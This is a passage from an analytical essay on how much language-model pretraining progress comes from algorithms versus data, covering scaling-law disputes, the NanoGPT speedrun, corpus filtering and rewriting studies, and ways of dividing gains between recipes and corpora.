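The other change that matters much more at scale is how developers divide a compute budget. With a fixed budget, they can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally.

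Kaplan's rule went wrong for fairly mundane reasons. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to Kaplan leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result partly by using the same warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so a model with 10 million parameters trained on the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter would finish training long before the warm-up ended.

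Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula for loss to estimate how much compute the mistake wasted, without training any models. They assumed the formula was correct, calculated the loss that Kaplan's allocation would give for each budget, and then calculated the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best allocation. At 10²³ FLOP, their version of Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The resulting multiplier, which is the original budget divided by the smaller one, is close to 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 3.4 at 10²² and about 7 at 10²³.

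This counts as an algorithmic change because it doesn't require a different kind of text. A developer with a large enough corpus could make the switch by training a smaller model on more of it, but other developers would have to collect more text or repeat what they had. In the example, the better allocation uses about 15 times as many tokens, so part of the benefit was available only to organizations with a lot of data.

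The calculation depends on the accuracy of the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula in which the benefit of more parameters depends on the amount of text, and vice versa. At the compute of the largest current models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of 100 between the two formulas. The conclusion that Kaplan's rule used too little text is much more reliable than the particular multiplier.

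### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to the compute that leading developers used in 2023 and combined them with the Kaplan correction, the smaller Transformer improvements and the allowance for mixture-of-experts models. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla together contribute roughly 1,270×, and everything else contributes less than 3×. Because these gains multiply, their shares are best compared in logarithms, where the two switches make up 88% of the total.

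Gundlach and colleagues had reported 6,930× in the first version of the paper, and its listing for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives that figure. A revision that halves the total is not surprising, because the total is extrapolated from training runs near or below 10¹⁸ FLOP to a target about five orders of magnitude larger. When the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The same two changes accounted for most of the gain in all these cases, so that finding is more robust than the total.

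An error of 25% might be plausible. The statistical error is tiny, at most 0.001 on each exponent, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the LSTMs could have been trained better. The researchers started from an early LSTM recipe that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. Turning dropout off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, more than all the Transformer refinements combined. The researchers looked for other settings that hurt the LSTMs, and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. They acknowledge that better tuning at every size could narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers or change how it scales.

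The gap between LSTMs and Transformers also depends on which LSTM is tested. The paper uses a plain design from before 2018, which is reasonable for measuring historical progress. But *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modern descendant of the LSTM competes well with Transformers, because it uses less compute to combine information across a text, which leaves more for a larger model. Some of the historical gap therefore comes from weaknesses of older recurrent networks that researchers later fixed, rather than from the Transformer's attention mechanism.

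The corpus may affect the exponents too. In one comparison with other work, Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.094 for their Transformer, close to the result of a study that used the same tokenizer and slightly different text. The Chinchilla study, which used a different tokenizer and different text, found 0.154. Differences in method could explain some of the gap between these two Transformer results, but it is more than twice the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM. An experiment on a single corpus cannot show whether better text would have changed the curves as much as better architecture did.

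### Progress compared with what?

Scale-dependent gains also make the rate of software progress depend on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues project that its multiplier over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm stays the same. They assume that its advantage over an ordinary Transformer is a constant 2×, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

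This affects the statistical estimates, which treat software quality as a function of the date. Compute for leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so an old invention becomes more valuable each year because training runs are larger. If a fit attributes this growth in value to the passage of time, the result will look like a steady stream of new algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of the effect with figures from the first version of the paper. By 2025, the projected total gain over an LSTM is 21,400× at the compute that leading developers use, but only 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The switch to Transformers provides most of the gain even at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

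Forethought thinks the paper may understate the effect, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also seems to grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that, at 10²² FLOP, a model using about 3% of its parameters for each token can be more than 7 times as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues say that the gains from recent methods of adding experts may depend on scale, but that these methods fall outside the period they studied. If Forethought is right, progress relative to an ordinary Transformer in the earlier example is not zero, and the 3,360× figure is too low.

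### Why the remainder does not measure data

Data may have contributed more than the factor these experiments leave unexplained. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues explained 6,930× of a 22,000× gain, which left a factor of 3.18. They suggested that it might come from data selection, better tokenizers or a long tail of smaller inventions. Some readers concluded that data could have contributed at most a factor of 3 in 11 years.

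That conclusion doesn't follow. With the revised total, the remainder is about 6.5×, and it falls from 45× to 0.6× as the total goes from 485× to 35,860×, the ends of its range. A remainder below 1× would mean that the known inventions account for more progress than occurred. The 22,000× figure is also very uncertain, so a small difference between two numbers like these could easily be due to chance.

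The experiments don't measure the effect of data either, because every run used C4. The paper's only figures for data come from other work. One large study found that most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, although its own filtered dataset reportedly did 10 times better. These comparisons cover only general web corpora, not expert-written solutions, synthetic problems or practice environments, which are the kinds of data Millidge had most in mind.

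More fundamentally, both totals are based on loss, which barely reflects the benefit of targeted data such as worked math problems. The 22,000× would include hardly any of that benefit, so subtracting the contribution of known algorithms could not reveal it.

One of the paper's coauthors made much the same point in an online discussion, writing that the paper does not claim that data fills the remaining gap, and certainly does not claim to explain improvements in capabilities more broadly. The coauthor personally thinks that many specific changes have led to many specific differences in what models can do, and that these are hard to count in the same units. The coauthor also thought the main findings would stand even if the total had differed from earlier estimates by a factor of ten, since they concern the dependence on scale and on the reference model. This seems right. The paper is good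 evidence that a few old algorithmic advances matter a great deal at large scale, but it provides very little evidence about how much data has mattered.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a check that doesn't require extrapolating from LSTMs. Contributors try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public web corpus, as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Because the target and corpus are fixed, contributors can speed up training only by changing the recipe or the software that runs it. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

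*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by Hans Gundlach, estimates this progress at about 1.6× a year. It treats the starting recipe as typical of GPT-2 in 2019 and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026. Without that adjustment, the rate appears to be more than sixfold a year. METR's classification supports the adjustment. Techniques imported from existing papers and software libraries account for 6.7× of the speedup, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0×, and inventions made in the competition for only 1.6×. Most of the first 20 records brought an old recipe up to date. Contributors' own inventions improved the time by roughly 1.3× a year.

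Gundlach had an AI model assign each record to its most important type of innovation, and found that architecture, a broad category that includes changes to activation functions and to the connections between layers, contributed the most. Many records combine several changes, so the split is rough. METR, which also used an AI model to help sort the records, found that architecture dominated early on, followed by attention and the division of work among chips, and later by optimizers and low-level code. Much of the gain came from fairly simple changes. METR attributes about 21× of the 31× to ideas it rates as shallow or moderately deep. For example, adopting a newly released attention library gave a 30% speedup.

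The competition measures time, not FLOP, so some of the improvement could come from using the chips better. Gundlach estimates that such changes contributed only about 1.1×, probably because the starting code was already well optimized. They matter more over a longer period. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training time on fixed hardware has fallen by a factor of about 707 since the original GPT-2, which includes gains from faster arithmetic and better use of memory. Whitfill's rate for FLOP alone, though, is also 1.6–1.7× a year.

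The speedrun's rate of 1.6× a year is almost identical to the 1.58× that Gundlach derives from the first version of the paper for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and it is partly a coincidence. The paper's rate covers 2012 to 2023, and most of the progress in that period comes from the switch to Transformers, while the speedrun began with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun's rate implies 6.77×.

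Part of that difference might come from tricks that work at only one model size. Because the model, corpus and target are fixed, contributors can tune a learning rate or batch size to this exact task. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Unlike scale-dependent gains, these tricks may stop working altogether in another model. A second track with a 350-million-parameter model has seen similar though slightly smaller improvements. This is some evidence that the improvements hold across a threefold range of size, but leading models are much larger.

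At least one speedrun invention, the Muon optimizer from the third record, was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In a later note, METR (2026) cites Muon's wide adoption as evidence that the speedrun resembles real pre-training research, though it stresses the enormous difference in scale. But Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the family of optimizers that includes Muon shrank from 1.4× to 1.1× as models grew, so Muon may help less in a large model than it does in the speedrun.

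The pace has also been uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. A rate measured over the first half of 2025 would have been close to zero.

Every contributor to the speedrun trains on the same text, so it cannot measure what a better corpus would add. Gundlach's rough guess from replications of GPT-2 is that better text, more text and less repetition would raise the total from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year.

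## Experiments that change the data and keep the algorithm fixed

Researchers can measure the effect of better text by reversing the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun, keeping the model, optimizer and training budget the same and changing only the corpus. The DataComp-LM project made this a shared test in 2024. It supplied 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and standard training setups, so anyone who proposed a filter could train the same model as everyone else and compare scores. One setup trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens.

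### How developers improve a corpus

A crawled web page is mostly code, menus and advertising, so developers first extract the readable text and then remove duplicates. For example, *InfoLaw* (2026) started with 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-identical documents.

Simple rules remove much of the rest. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several common rules separately to the same sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only English pages left 28% of the text, removing pages with too much internal repetition left 45%, and requiring at least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of", left 50%. A full set of such rules, modeled on the RefinedWeb corpus, left 13%.

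Classifiers then pick out the pages that look most useful. DataComp-LM's best filter was a small, fast classifier trained to tell ordinary web pages from two kinds of good example: explanations from a Reddit forum and synthetic answers to instructions. It did better than more elaborate methods, including asking a language model to grade each page. It produced DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of about 3.8 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is another widely used corpus from 2024. Its developers had Llama 3 70B grade pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained their classifier on the grades.

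Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to include. Nvidia's *CLIMB* method groups documents by meaning, trains a small model on different mixtures of the groups, and uses the results to search for a better mixture. Finally, developers can have a language model rewrite pages, for instance as questions and answers.

### Why loss is a poor measure here

Researchers cannot rank corpora by each model's loss on its own training text, because a model trained on one advertisement copied a million times would have almost no loss despite having learned almost nothing.

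Testing every model on the same outside text helps, but the result depends on which text is used. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested their models on held-out web pages and 16 other collections, such as legal opinions and medical abstracts. They ranked their filters by fitted scaling-law parameters, and the rankings agreed only moderately between collections, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores but not loss on text that people consider high-quality.

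Most studies therefore use benchmarks. These have the opposite problem, because a filter can select text that resembles the tests, even when nobody intends it. For example, DataComp-LM chose its filter's examples of good text by trying different sources and checking benchmark scores.

### What filtering is worth

The clearest compute multipliers come from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple. They trained 53 models on each of several corpora, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each corpus, they fitted a curve relating a model's size and amount of training text to how well it predicts the answers to ten benchmarks, then converted the curve's predictions to accuracy. This let them estimate how much compute a model needs on each corpus to reach the same accuracy.

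The BETR filter ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions. On each of two large pools of web text, models trained on BETR-filtered data reached a given accuracy with 4.7 times less compute than models trained on the whole pool. Compared with models trained on data from DataComp-LM's filter, they needed 1.8 times less compute on one pool and 2.5 times less on the other. Dividing these figures implies that DataComp-LM's filter reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6 on the first pool and 1.9 on the second. Both pools had already gone through basic cleaning, so these figures exclude any gain from that step.

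The gain also varies a lot between tests. For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first pool, DataComp-LM's filter raised the average score from 63.3 to 64.8. More than half of that gain came from MMLU, the broad knowledge test, which rose from 54.6 to 63.1, while HellaSwag and two trivia tests stayed level or fell slightly. On the second pool, BETR's multiplier over no filtering ranged from 1.8× on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns to 10.4× on grade-school science. A single multiplier for "better data" therefore depends heavily on which tests are averaged.

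A strict filter becomes less useful with scale. In the study, models did best when trained on the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% at 10²³. The trend appeared even before any text was repeated, so larger models seem to benefit from variety. BETR kept its lead over DataComp-LM's filter in the 7-billion-parameter runs, which used about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports similar numbers for a method that selects documents by which parts of an existing model they activate. Its average multipliers are 1.27× to 2.42× over other selection methods on six benchmarks. These gains probably can't be multiplied by those from BETR, because both methods select the more useful pages from a web crawl and may select many of the same ones.

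### Scaling laws for 23 corpora

Ardalani and colleagues did the largest study of how the benefit changes with scale. They made 23 corpora from Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 by rewriting, and trained over 2,000 models with the same architecture, optimizer and learning rate. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each corpus.

Removing exact copies cut the text to 83% of its original size and, according to the paper, cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. The paper also claims that removing near-copies as well cut compute by a factor of 300 compared with no deduplication, and by a factor of 10 compared with removing only exact copies. These figures are inconsistent, since the factors of 100 and 10 imply a total of 1,000, not 300.

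There are stronger reasons to doubt them. The largest filtering runs used at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the published curves extend to 10³⁵. The fitted irreducible loss falls from 0.50 to 0.05 when exact copies are removed, a large drop for two corpora that share most of their text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 1.9 on C4, and a value near zero would mean that a perfect model could predict human writing almost exactly. Deduplication very likely helps, but this study doesn't give a usable multiplier for it.

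Its more useful finding is that the curves cross. No corpus was best at every scale, and the best choice also depended on whether compute, text or model size was the limit. The fitted curves also imply that, at the compute used to train a large current model, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs between corpora by a factor of up to 182. If even a small part of that difference is real, a fixed recipe biases the comparison, because a ratio that suits one corpus will put another at a disadvantage.

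Ardalani and colleagues also conclude that better data can change a scaling law's exponent, not just its coefficient. This conflicts with Liu and Gore's argument that current language models all share the same exponents. If Ardalani and colleagues are right, some data gains would grow with compute, as the Transformer's advantage does. But in their fits, corpora with larger exponents nearly always have larger coefficients too, with correlations of roughly 0.9. That pattern is common when the training runs cover too narrow a range to estimate the two separately, so the evidence for a change in exponents is weak.

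### Text rewritten by a model

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested how rewriting web pages affects the models trained on them. In each run, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens and scored it on 12 benchmarks. In most runs, half of the text was original web pages and half was pages that another model had rewritten.

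Of the existing corpora the researchers tried, DCLM had the highest average score, 13.77. Only one of eight rewriting prompts from earlier work clearly beat it. Turning pages into math problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials worked better, with scores of 14.30 to 15.31. The researchers then chose the best model to do the rewriting and built FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token corpus whose table version scored 17.18.

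The rewriting model didn't need to be very capable. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced better training text than the 27-billion-parameter version (15.31 against 14.76). The best results came from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that often failed to follow the instructions. In one sample, 68% of its math problems had complete solutions, compared with 100% for the similarly sized Qwen3. But Qwen3's output was much more repetitive, and the researchers think SmolLM2's greater variety mattered more than correct formatting. So the gain doesn't seem to come mainly from copying a stronger model's knowledge, as it would in ordinary distillation.

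The researchers didn't measure how much extra compute a model trained on an ordinary corpus would need to catch up, so the results allow only a rough comparison, not a proper compute multiplier. Adding rewritten text raised scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points in repeated runs at four model sizes. Among models trained on the math version, going from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, which takes about 12 times the compute, also added 4.7 points. But 12× would overstate the value of rewriting, because all the models were trained on 21 billion tokens, too few for the largest ones to benefit fully from their size. A better use of the same compute would have added more.

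The gain in points was about the same at all four model sizes, but nobody varied the amount of text along with model size. Ardalani and colleagues likewise found that mixing synthetic and natural text worked better than using either alone, and that the best mixture changed with scale.

Part of the gain may come from matching the format of the tests. In one comparison, the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to a 12-test average. On HellaSwag, the same format scored lower than DCLM, at 7.66 against 9.25. The researchers warn that general data quality differs from "benchmark-format alignment".

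Rewriting also uses compute that is not counted in the student's training figure. Each experiment needed about 10.5 billion rewritten tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating them with SmolLM2 takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the 1.5 × 10²⁰ used to train the student. This estimate excludes reading the original pages and training SmolLM2 itself. The rewriting compute per model falls if many developers use the same corpus.

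### Why filtering runs into a limit

A stricter filter leaves less text, so a developer who needs more must loosen the filter or repeat the remaining text. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding that the benefit of repetition starts to decline after about four passes through a corpus.

Suppose a developer can choose among three versions of a web dataset. The loosely filtered version has 24 trillion tokens, about the size of DataComp-LM's RefinedWeb pool. The strictly filtered version has 3.8 trillion, like DCLM-Baseline. A very strict version keeps the best tenth of that, or 0.38 trillion. The developer follows the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter.

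| Model size | Tokens needed | Passes over 24 trillion | Passes over 3.8 trillion | Passes over 0.38 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 2 trillion | 0.08 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 20 trillion | 0.8 | 5 | 53 |

We assume, for simplicity, that a token keeps its full value for four passes and is worth a tenth as much after that. For the larger model, 20 trillion tokens from the strict version are then worth about 15.7 trillion fresh ones, so the strict version is the better choice if each of its tokens is at least 1.3 times as useful as a token of the loose text. The very strict version is worth only about 3.4 trillion fresh tokens, so its tokens would have to be about six times as useful. The smaller model can train on the strict version without repeating any tokens. The same filter can therefore be excellent in a small experiment and harmful in a training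 run that uses 100 times as much compute.

Experiments show the same pattern, though the point at which repetition starts to hurt varies. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), models trained on the top 10% of documents by quality overtook those trained on the top 1% as training continued, reaching a loss of 2.33 against 2.80 by 30 billion tokens. But *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over the RefinedWeb pool, which is ten times larger, as long as the researchers adjusted weight decay, a setting that helps prevent memorization.

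In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, a 300-million-parameter model got worse after too many passes over the data. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, models kept improving as they grew. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained models matched what the ordinary recipe would do with 3.75 times as much text, and the researchers estimate a limit of 5.17 times for much larger sets of models. These changes improve the recipe, but their main effect is to make a small, carefully filtered corpus more useful. A developer who combined them with a strict filter could not attribute the whole gain to either the recipe or the filter.

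With enough compute, filtering may stop helping. Mohri and colleagues took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions. On the smallest sample, the unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over the largest. Large models even gained from documents with randomly shuffled words, presumably because words about the same subject still appeared together.

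Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the RefinedWeb version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs to date, so filtering still matters in practice. The result suggests that much of the benefit of filtering is that a model reaches a given ability sooner, and that a larger or longer-trained model could have learned the same things from the full web. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) formally separates curation that saves compute within a limited budget from curation that improves what a model can eventually learn. Its experiments go up to 1.1 billion parameters. A compute multiplier measured in a small experiment combines both effects, but only the improvement in what a model can eventually learn would last as compute grows.

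### GPT-2 as an accounting exercise

Researchers can also compare an old model with a cheap modern copy, such as Andrej Karpathy's nanochat. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. By January 2026, nanochat needed only three hours on eight H100 chips to beat GPT-2's average on 22 tests, a 600-fold reduction in cost (Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't say how much each contributed.

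In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes attributed 8× of this to data, 6× to hardware and 2.5× to hardware-specific optimization. He gave data a large share because OpenAI collected GPT-2's corpus, WebText, simply by following links from Reddit, whereas nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu. His reasoning also rests on the tests, which measure knowledge and reasoning rather than loss.

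The data factor depends on the estimates for the other three. In the analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, Gundlach put the hardware gain at about 11×, which would reduce the data factor to 4.4. The 11× estimate seems too high because it uses a peak speed for the H100 that ordinary 16-bit training can't reach. The usual 16-bit peak is about half as fast, which brings the hardware gain close to Byrnes's 6×. The optimization factor is also uncertain. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that the share of a chip's peak speed they achieved varied by less than a factor of two. If optimization contributed only 1.5×, the data factor would have to rise to 13 to keep the same total.

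Gundlach's estimate for data is lower, at about 2–4×, but it covers only the quality of the text for a corpus of fixed size, while Byrnes's 8× covers everything about the data. Gundlach thinks GPT-2's main problem was how OpenAI used its data. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, which a larger corpus would have avoided, and it didn't know the best amount of text for a model of that size. Gundlach suggests that fixing these problems could have made GPT-2 much cheaper to train without any improvement in the text itself. These changes and better text together make up the tenfold gain mentioned with the speedrun, which is close to Byrnes's figure.

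Most of that disagreement is therefore about how to define progress in data. The larger number is relevant if progress includes having more data, and the smaller one if it means only that models learn more from each page. The two numbers also come from different tests. Gundlach relies mainly on HellaSwag, where FineWeb-Edu may have an advantage because its text resembles the questions.

Both estimates are uncertain because OpenAI never published how long it trained GPT-2. Karpathy puts the total at 100 billion tokens, which would be about ten passes over roughly 10 billion. A copy of the largest GPT-2 matched the original's HellaSwag score after fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a saving of at least 3.3× if Karpathy's figure is right. But Gundlach thinks the number of passes could be three times higher or lower. The saving would nearly disappear if GPT-2 was trained on 33 billion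 tokens, and would be 10× if it was trained on 300 billion.

Even if the 100 billion figure is right, it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from better text. Under the crude rule from the filtering example, ten passes over 10 billion tokens are worth about 46 billion fresh ones. Repetition would then account for a factor of about 2.2 and better text for only about 1.5. If repeated text loses its value more slowly than the rule assumes, better text accounts for more.

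Swapping the dataset directly gives a cleaner estimate, but for a much shorter period. In March 2026 a contributor changed nanochat's corpus to ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token mixture that Nvidia built with CLIMB. The time to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a gain of about 1.4× from the data if nothing else in the run changed. The same method could test the larger claims about GPT-2 by training nanochat on a reconstruction of WebText, once with ten passes over the original amount and once with enough similar text to avoid repetition. At nanochat's prices, each run would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most.

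## Experiments that cross old and new recipes with old and new data

The switch to ClimbMix showed how much time a new corpus saved with nanochat's own recipe, but the same corpus might have saved more or less time with GPT-2's recipe. Millidge's crossed test would settle such questions. Millidge suggested using the Pile as the 2022 corpus and Qwen3's training set as the 2025 corpus.

Training each recipe on each corpus lets a researcher measure the new corpus's effect under both recipes and the new recipe's effect on both corpora. If the two measurements of an effect agree, recipe and data are independent, and the researcher can multiply their compute multipliers. Otherwise, the recipe and data interact.

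Outsiders can't run Millidge's exact version, because Alibaba has not published Qwen3's training set. The closest public experiment is broader and uses much smaller models.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The corpora range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens and imitates GPT-2's corpus, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

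Patel and Han trained combinations of these with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tuned the learning rate and repeated some runs with different random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance. They scored the models on OLMES, the set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks mentioned earlier.

Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is large enough to supply that many tokens without repetition. The experiment therefore mostly measures text quality and captures little of the benefit of newer corpora being larger.

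At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han find a gain of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from recipes over the six years. That is about 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× for recipes. Their intervals for the yearly rates cover one standard deviation, so 95% intervals would be roughly twice as wide.

They summarize the result as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. This ratio depends on the length of the period. If both rates continued for another six years, it would rise to 10.5, even though their relative pace had not changed. Comparing the logarithms of the gains avoids this problem and puts the data gain at about 1.9 times the recipe gain.

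The figure for recipes is close to one that Byrnes reached by a different method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements of this kind total less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer.

### Are the two effects independent?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent. They base this on a grid of scores for recipes paired with corpora at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A linear model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variance in the scores.

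Patel and Han's compute figures suggest the opposite. If the gains were independent, moving from the 2019 recipe and corpus to the 2025 recipe and corpus should reduce the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But they put the joint gain at 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years.

An R² of 0.88 doesn't rule out an interaction of this size. For example, data alone might give 12×, the recipe alone 3.7× and both together 15×. An additive model fitted to the logarithms of these gains, with zero for the 2019 pair, has an R² of 0.94, even though the joint gain is a third of what it would be if the two gains were independent. Most of the variance comes from the large difference between old and new data, which an additive model captures well. The 12% that the model leaves unexplained in the real grid could be interaction or noise, and one seed per cell isn't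 enough to separate them.

The linear model describes scores, which convert to compute multipliers only under further assumptions. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds five points, whatever the recipe and corpus. A 12× gain then equals 5.4 points and a 3.7× gain equals 2.8 points. If the two gains are additive, the total is 8.2 points, or 44×, whereas a joint gain of 15× equals only 5.9 points. If the curves of score against compute bend, or their slopes differ between combinations of recipe and corpus, score gains can be additive even though the compute multipliers don't multiply.

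Some of the mismatch may be error. The separate yearly rates multiply to 1.88×, while the joint rate is 1.57×, and a modest error in a yearly rate compounds into a large one over six years. But overlap would not be surprising, since Gundlach and colleagues found that components within a recipe gave much less together than their separate gains implied.

Patel and Han don't specify what they held fixed, which also matters. They could have measured the gain from data with the 2019 recipe, the 2025 recipe or an average over all seven, and they had the same choice of corpora when measuring the gain from recipes. Some of these choices would rule out an interaction as the cause of the gap between 44× and 15×. For example, if they measured data with the 2019 recipe and recipes on the 2025 corpus, the two gains would be consecutive steps from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair and would have to multiply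 to the joint gain. The gap would then come entirely from noise or from the way they fitted the rates.

### Dividing a gain that depends on the order

If both gains start from the 2019 pair and the figures are accurate, data's share of the total depends on which change comes first. Changing the data first gives 12×, which leaves 1.25× for the recipe. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7×, which leaves about 4× for the data. Because the gains multiply, the table shows each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

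| Order of the changes | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to recipe | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, then recipe | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe, then data | 4.05× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 7.0× | 2.15× | 72% |

The last row is a Shapley value, which economists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. It credits each ingredient with its average contribution over every order in which the ingredients could be added (two orders for two ingredients, six for three). Epoch AI used this method to divide progress in image recognition, attributing about 45% to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Ho and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to calculate their shares for the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3.

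The 72% average would be the same if Patel and Han had measured both gains at the other end, with the 2025 recipe and the 2025 corpus held fixed, because the 92% and the 52% would trade places. So the average is a better summary than either figure alone, but it still assumes that the two single gains start from the same end and that all three numbers are accurate.

Averaging is a convention, and it doesn't remove the interaction. A developer who already has a 2025 corpus and wants to know what a newer recipe is worth needs the 1.25× figure. The 2.15× average fits neither that developer nor someone still using OpenWebText.

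Recipes and data improved side by side, and with the full grid a researcher could follow that history one year at a time. The first step would go from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2020 pair, averaging the results of changing the recipe first and changing the data first. The researcher would then repeat this for each year up to 2025. This would avoid relying on combinations nobody would have chosen, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. Each cell would need several seeds, because the difference between neighboring years is small compared with the noise.

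### Recipes and data affect different things

Another experiment helps explain why recipe and data might behave almost independently on some measures. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared each model's loss on held-out web text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Both losses fall as a model trains, and plotting one against the other traces a curve.

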